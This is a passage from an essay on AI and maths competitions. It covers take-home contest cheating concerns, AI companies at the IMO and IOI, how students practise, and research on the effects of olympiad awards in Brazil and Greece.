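Take-home contests have no such protection. In Canada, students who had just missed an invitation to the national olympiad used to get a second chance called the Repêchage, in which they had a week to send in full solutions to about eight problems. The February 2026 edition was the last. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026) reports that, for the first time in the contest's history, students needed a perfect score to advance, and that the organisers ended it because they feared cheating.

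The organisers' own records don't support this. The Canadian Mathematical Society (2026) put the cutoff at 81%, up from 71% the year before, and the median score rose from 55% to 63%. The Society said it was ending the contest to invite more students directly from the previous round and to hold the olympiad earlier, away from the March school break. It didn't mention AI or cheating. Some students may have used AI, but an easier paper or a stronger group would also have raised the scores. Leading models were at IMO gold level by then, so if students had simply handed in the models' answers, the median would probably have been much higher than 63%.

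The clearest case of AI cheating comes from programming. *University of Waterloo withholds prestigious coding competition results over suspected AI cheating* (Look, 2025) reports that students submitted code they did not write. The next year, entries for the contest's senior paper fell from 3,947 to 2,439 (michael-hldr, 2026, *Math Contests in Decline?*). michael-hldr thinks students may have stayed away because the previous year's entrants had worked for a result they never received.

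Entries for the same university's mathematics contests fell much less, by about 5 to 15% over two years. In the United States, entries fell about 5% for the main contest for older pupils and grew for the one for younger pupils. Because American numbers held up, it is hard to blame AI for the Canadian decline. michael-hldr suspects that the weak technology job market matters more, since many Canadian contestants hope to work in the field, but hasn't been able to confirm it.

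The best-known form of cheating in American contests is older than AI and involves selling the questions or answers in advance. Supervision does little to stop such leaks but works well against chatbot use. Bradford says that students' results in supervised contests have hardly changed, and the scores at the 2026 Canadian olympiad look like those of people working without AI. According to the Canadian Mathematical Society (2026), the best of the 95 competitors scored 31 out of 35, and the average was 11.1.

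### AI companies at the olympiads

AI's most visible effect on contestants at the 2025 IMO was on the publicity they received. sragavan99 (2025), who helped set and mark the problems, complained in *IMO 2025* that one company announced its model's result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Other companies quickly followed, and most news coverage of the contest was then about AI. sragavan99 welcomed research on AI reasoning but wanted someone outside the companies to set public rules for such tests. The rules for AI entries at the 2026 IMO partly met this request.

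Organisers of other olympiads have faced the same question. In July 2025 the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, learned that some AI companies had been invited to compete on site. According to the minutes of the IOI (2025), the idea came out of sponsorship talks, without the committee's involvement, and one member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence created a separate remote track for AI models in 2026. According to IOAI's *AI Model Track*, an organisation could enter one model free, or two if it was a sponsor, and each further model cost €25,000.

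AI companies also sponsor contests, as OpenAI does at the IMO. LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes how critics objected to the two companies' plan to sponsor a two-day student competition. Sponsorship can help keep a contest going, but organisers need to be free to say no when a sponsor also wants to enter a model or announce a score.

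### How students practise

Bradford is a high school student in New York who also takes university classes. The account is one person's testimony, and is more reliable on what Bradford has done and seen than on the Repêchage. Bradford says many students use AI instead of a search engine when they are stuck or reading about a topic. Contestants practise on old olympiads from all over the world, and solutions to some of those problems are hard to find. AI is also good at correcting grammar and turning a sketch into a clean diagram.

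Bradford once wrote a problem and solved it in about forty minutes. GPT-6 then found a much cleaner solution, by a different approach, in about three minutes. Even so, Bradford has found that skill at solving problems translates poorly into writing good ones. This may be because a solution is either right or wrong, so developers can train models on millions of attempts, whereas a good problem has to be interesting, new, and possible for a teenager to solve in ninety minutes.

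AI could still help problem setters check their proposals. A model might find a version of a problem online, or a routine calculation that makes it too easy. At the IMO, though, team leaders must keep their proposals secret, and the shortlist stays confidential until the end of the following year's contest. Pasting a proposal into a chatbot run by a company that also enters the IMO would be risky.

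Bradford doubts that AI has changed learning much. Khan Academy, an education charity, launched an experimental tutoring chatbot, but Bradford says that three years later few students use it, and that the big AI companies have mostly abandoned their own study modes. Bradford's friends, however, already enjoy mathematics and have a reason to do the work themselves. Students who only want to finish their homework may use the same tools differently.

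Serraille (2026), a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who also volunteers at olympiads, fears in *Rethinking Maths education* that students who let AI do their exercises will discover too late, or never, how shallow their understanding is. Serraille often leaves a talk or finishes a set of notes thinking the material is clear, then fails at the easiest application of it. Only going back and forth between the exercises and the notes fixes this. Students used to have to do the exercises, so they found the gaps in their understanding, but now AI can complete a whole sheet for them.

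A supervised contest makes this discovery hard to avoid. The 2011 junior version of the USAMO included an inequality that was routine for well-trained contestants. Chen recalls trying to solve it with an advanced theorem, "multivariable Jensen, whatever that meant", and understanding only years later which basic skills had been missing. A student who has relied on a chatbot all year will get the same kind of lesson.

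### Friends and hard work

Chen's *Lessons from math olympiads* describes what contests offer people who never become mathematicians. Chen used to think contests were mainly for showing students more interesting mathematics than they see at school. Chen still values that, but now believes there are two bigger benefits.

First, competitions give contestants a community. Contestants stay in touch all year through group chats, and Chen compares this to joining the student body of a top university four years early. The community works because most of them try to get the best score they can and don't worry about how others do. For some people, the highlight of one American team contest is the long bus ride there. Organisers also emphasise friendship. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026), Gregor Dolinar encouraged contestants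 at the opening of the 2026 IMO to build friendships and learn about each other's cultures.

AI does little to directly weaken the community that competitions create. Bradford, who talked about problem solving with people from Hong Kong, Italy and Brazil in a single month, says AI "can't be a community of ambitious students". But students will have fewer of these conversations if they ask a chatbot instead of a friend when they are stuck, and if a contest loses a third of its entrants, those who remain will have a third fewer people to meet there.

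The second benefit Chen describes is the experience of working for a long time on something difficult. Students learn to persist, but also to recognise when a problem is too hard for them and give up. They learn to write clearly, because a complicated argument fails if it is badly organised. They also have to plan their own training, since few school teachers can help with USAMO problems. Chen regrets that coaching deprives students of some of that practice.

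AI is a greater threat here. In the past, a student stuck on an obscure problem often had to keep thinking, but now they can get a solution in three minutes. An AI tutor that planned a student's training would have the same drawback as a coach, and far more students could afford one. But contestants can't use the tutor in the exam, which gives those who want to do well a much stronger reason to keep struggling alone than homework does.

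Chen even sees a benefit in losing. The USAMO has twelve winners a year, and far more students work hard to win, so it teaches students that effort doesn't guarantee success. The coach Zuming Feng once told a top student that failing would be better for them. Chen took a while to see the point, which is that nearly all the benefit comes from the other 363 days of the year, whatever happens during the two-day exam. On this view, it matters very little that a computer would have scored full marks, or that another student did.

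### Drawing students to mathematics

The best evidence that contests change what students do comes from Brazil. According to IMPA's *Brazilian Ministry of Education launches 'All of Mathematics' at OBMEP awards ceremony*, the federal government created the public schools olympiad in 2005 to encourage the study of mathematics and identify talent. Pupils sit a first paper at their own schools, and roughly the top 5% in each school, or 800,000 in all, go on to a three-hour exam at a regional centre. The best 2,300 get medals and the next 30,000 an honourable mention.

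*Recognizing Performance* (Moreira, 2017) measured the effect of the honourable mention, which comes with a certificate but no money or training. School staff announce the winner in class. Like Agarwal and Gaule's test at the IMO's medal boundaries, the study uses near misses, comparing classes where one pupil narrowly earned the award with classes where one narrowly missed it. The data covered five million pupils in 170,000 classes.

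The winners did better in later olympiads for at least two years. Their classmates also improved, by about a fifth as much, for one year. Classmates of a narrow winner were also about 10% more likely to enrol at a selective university. The gains went mainly to pupils already in the top quarter, and pupils in other classes of the same year did not benefit. This suggests that seeing someone they knew succeed made strong pupils think they could do it too.

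Moreira warns that the comparison can't rule out another explanation, that classes with a narrow loser became discouraged. The study also measures the effect of an award among pupils who had all taken part, so it doesn't show what they gained from entering. IMPA, which runs the olympiad, cites research that found participants' average mathematics scores were 1.91 points higher than those of pupils at schools that didn't take part. But according to Moreira, 89% of eligible schools take part, and the remaining 11% may differ in many other ways.

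*The Impact of Talented Peers*, a Greek study by Megalokonomou, Vlassopoulos and Zenou, also found an effect on schoolmates. It compared year groups and classes that happened to include a winner of a national mathematics award with others in the same school. Boys who had a male winner among them did slightly better in standardised exams, by 4.5% of a standard deviation, but girls showed no overall gain.

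In Moreira's study, Brazilian pupils who miss the award never learn their score or rank, so winners learn from the certificate that they are in the top 4% of a strong national field. This suggests that AI would weaken this benefit if pupils could earn a certificate with a chatbot, because the certificate would then carry much less information. The Brazilian award depends on an exam at a centre, so it should keep its value, but prizes for work done at home may not.

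AI could also make mathematics itself less attractive to young people. Bradford says most of the students they talk to aren't excessively worried about whether human mathematics will still matter. If michael-hldr is right that many contestants want jobs in technology, AI's effect on those jobs may influence them more than its olympiad scores do.

### Finding talent

Contests also bring unusual students to the attention of people who can help them. Perry Dai won the prize for the best solutions at the 2026 Canadian olympiad. On one problem he proved a much better bound than the setters expected, and on another he used ideas from algebraic number theory. The official solutions now include variants of both. The Canadian Mathematical Society's *2026 CMO Results* (2026) calls this level of creativity a reminder of why the organisers hold the contest. An AI system might have found the same arguments,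 but the organisers would not have learned anything about Dai.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend using olympiad results more widely to award scholarships, because high scorers are much more likely to succeed in research later. A supervised exam can still identify these students. If students take a contest at home, a scholarship committee would now need another check, such as an interview about the solutions.

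The link between IMO scores and careers could still weaken. The contestants researchers have followed began their careers when finding a proof was the slowest part of most mathematical research. If AI takes over much of that work, mathematicians may need to be better at choosing questions and explaining answers, skills the IMO doesn't test much.
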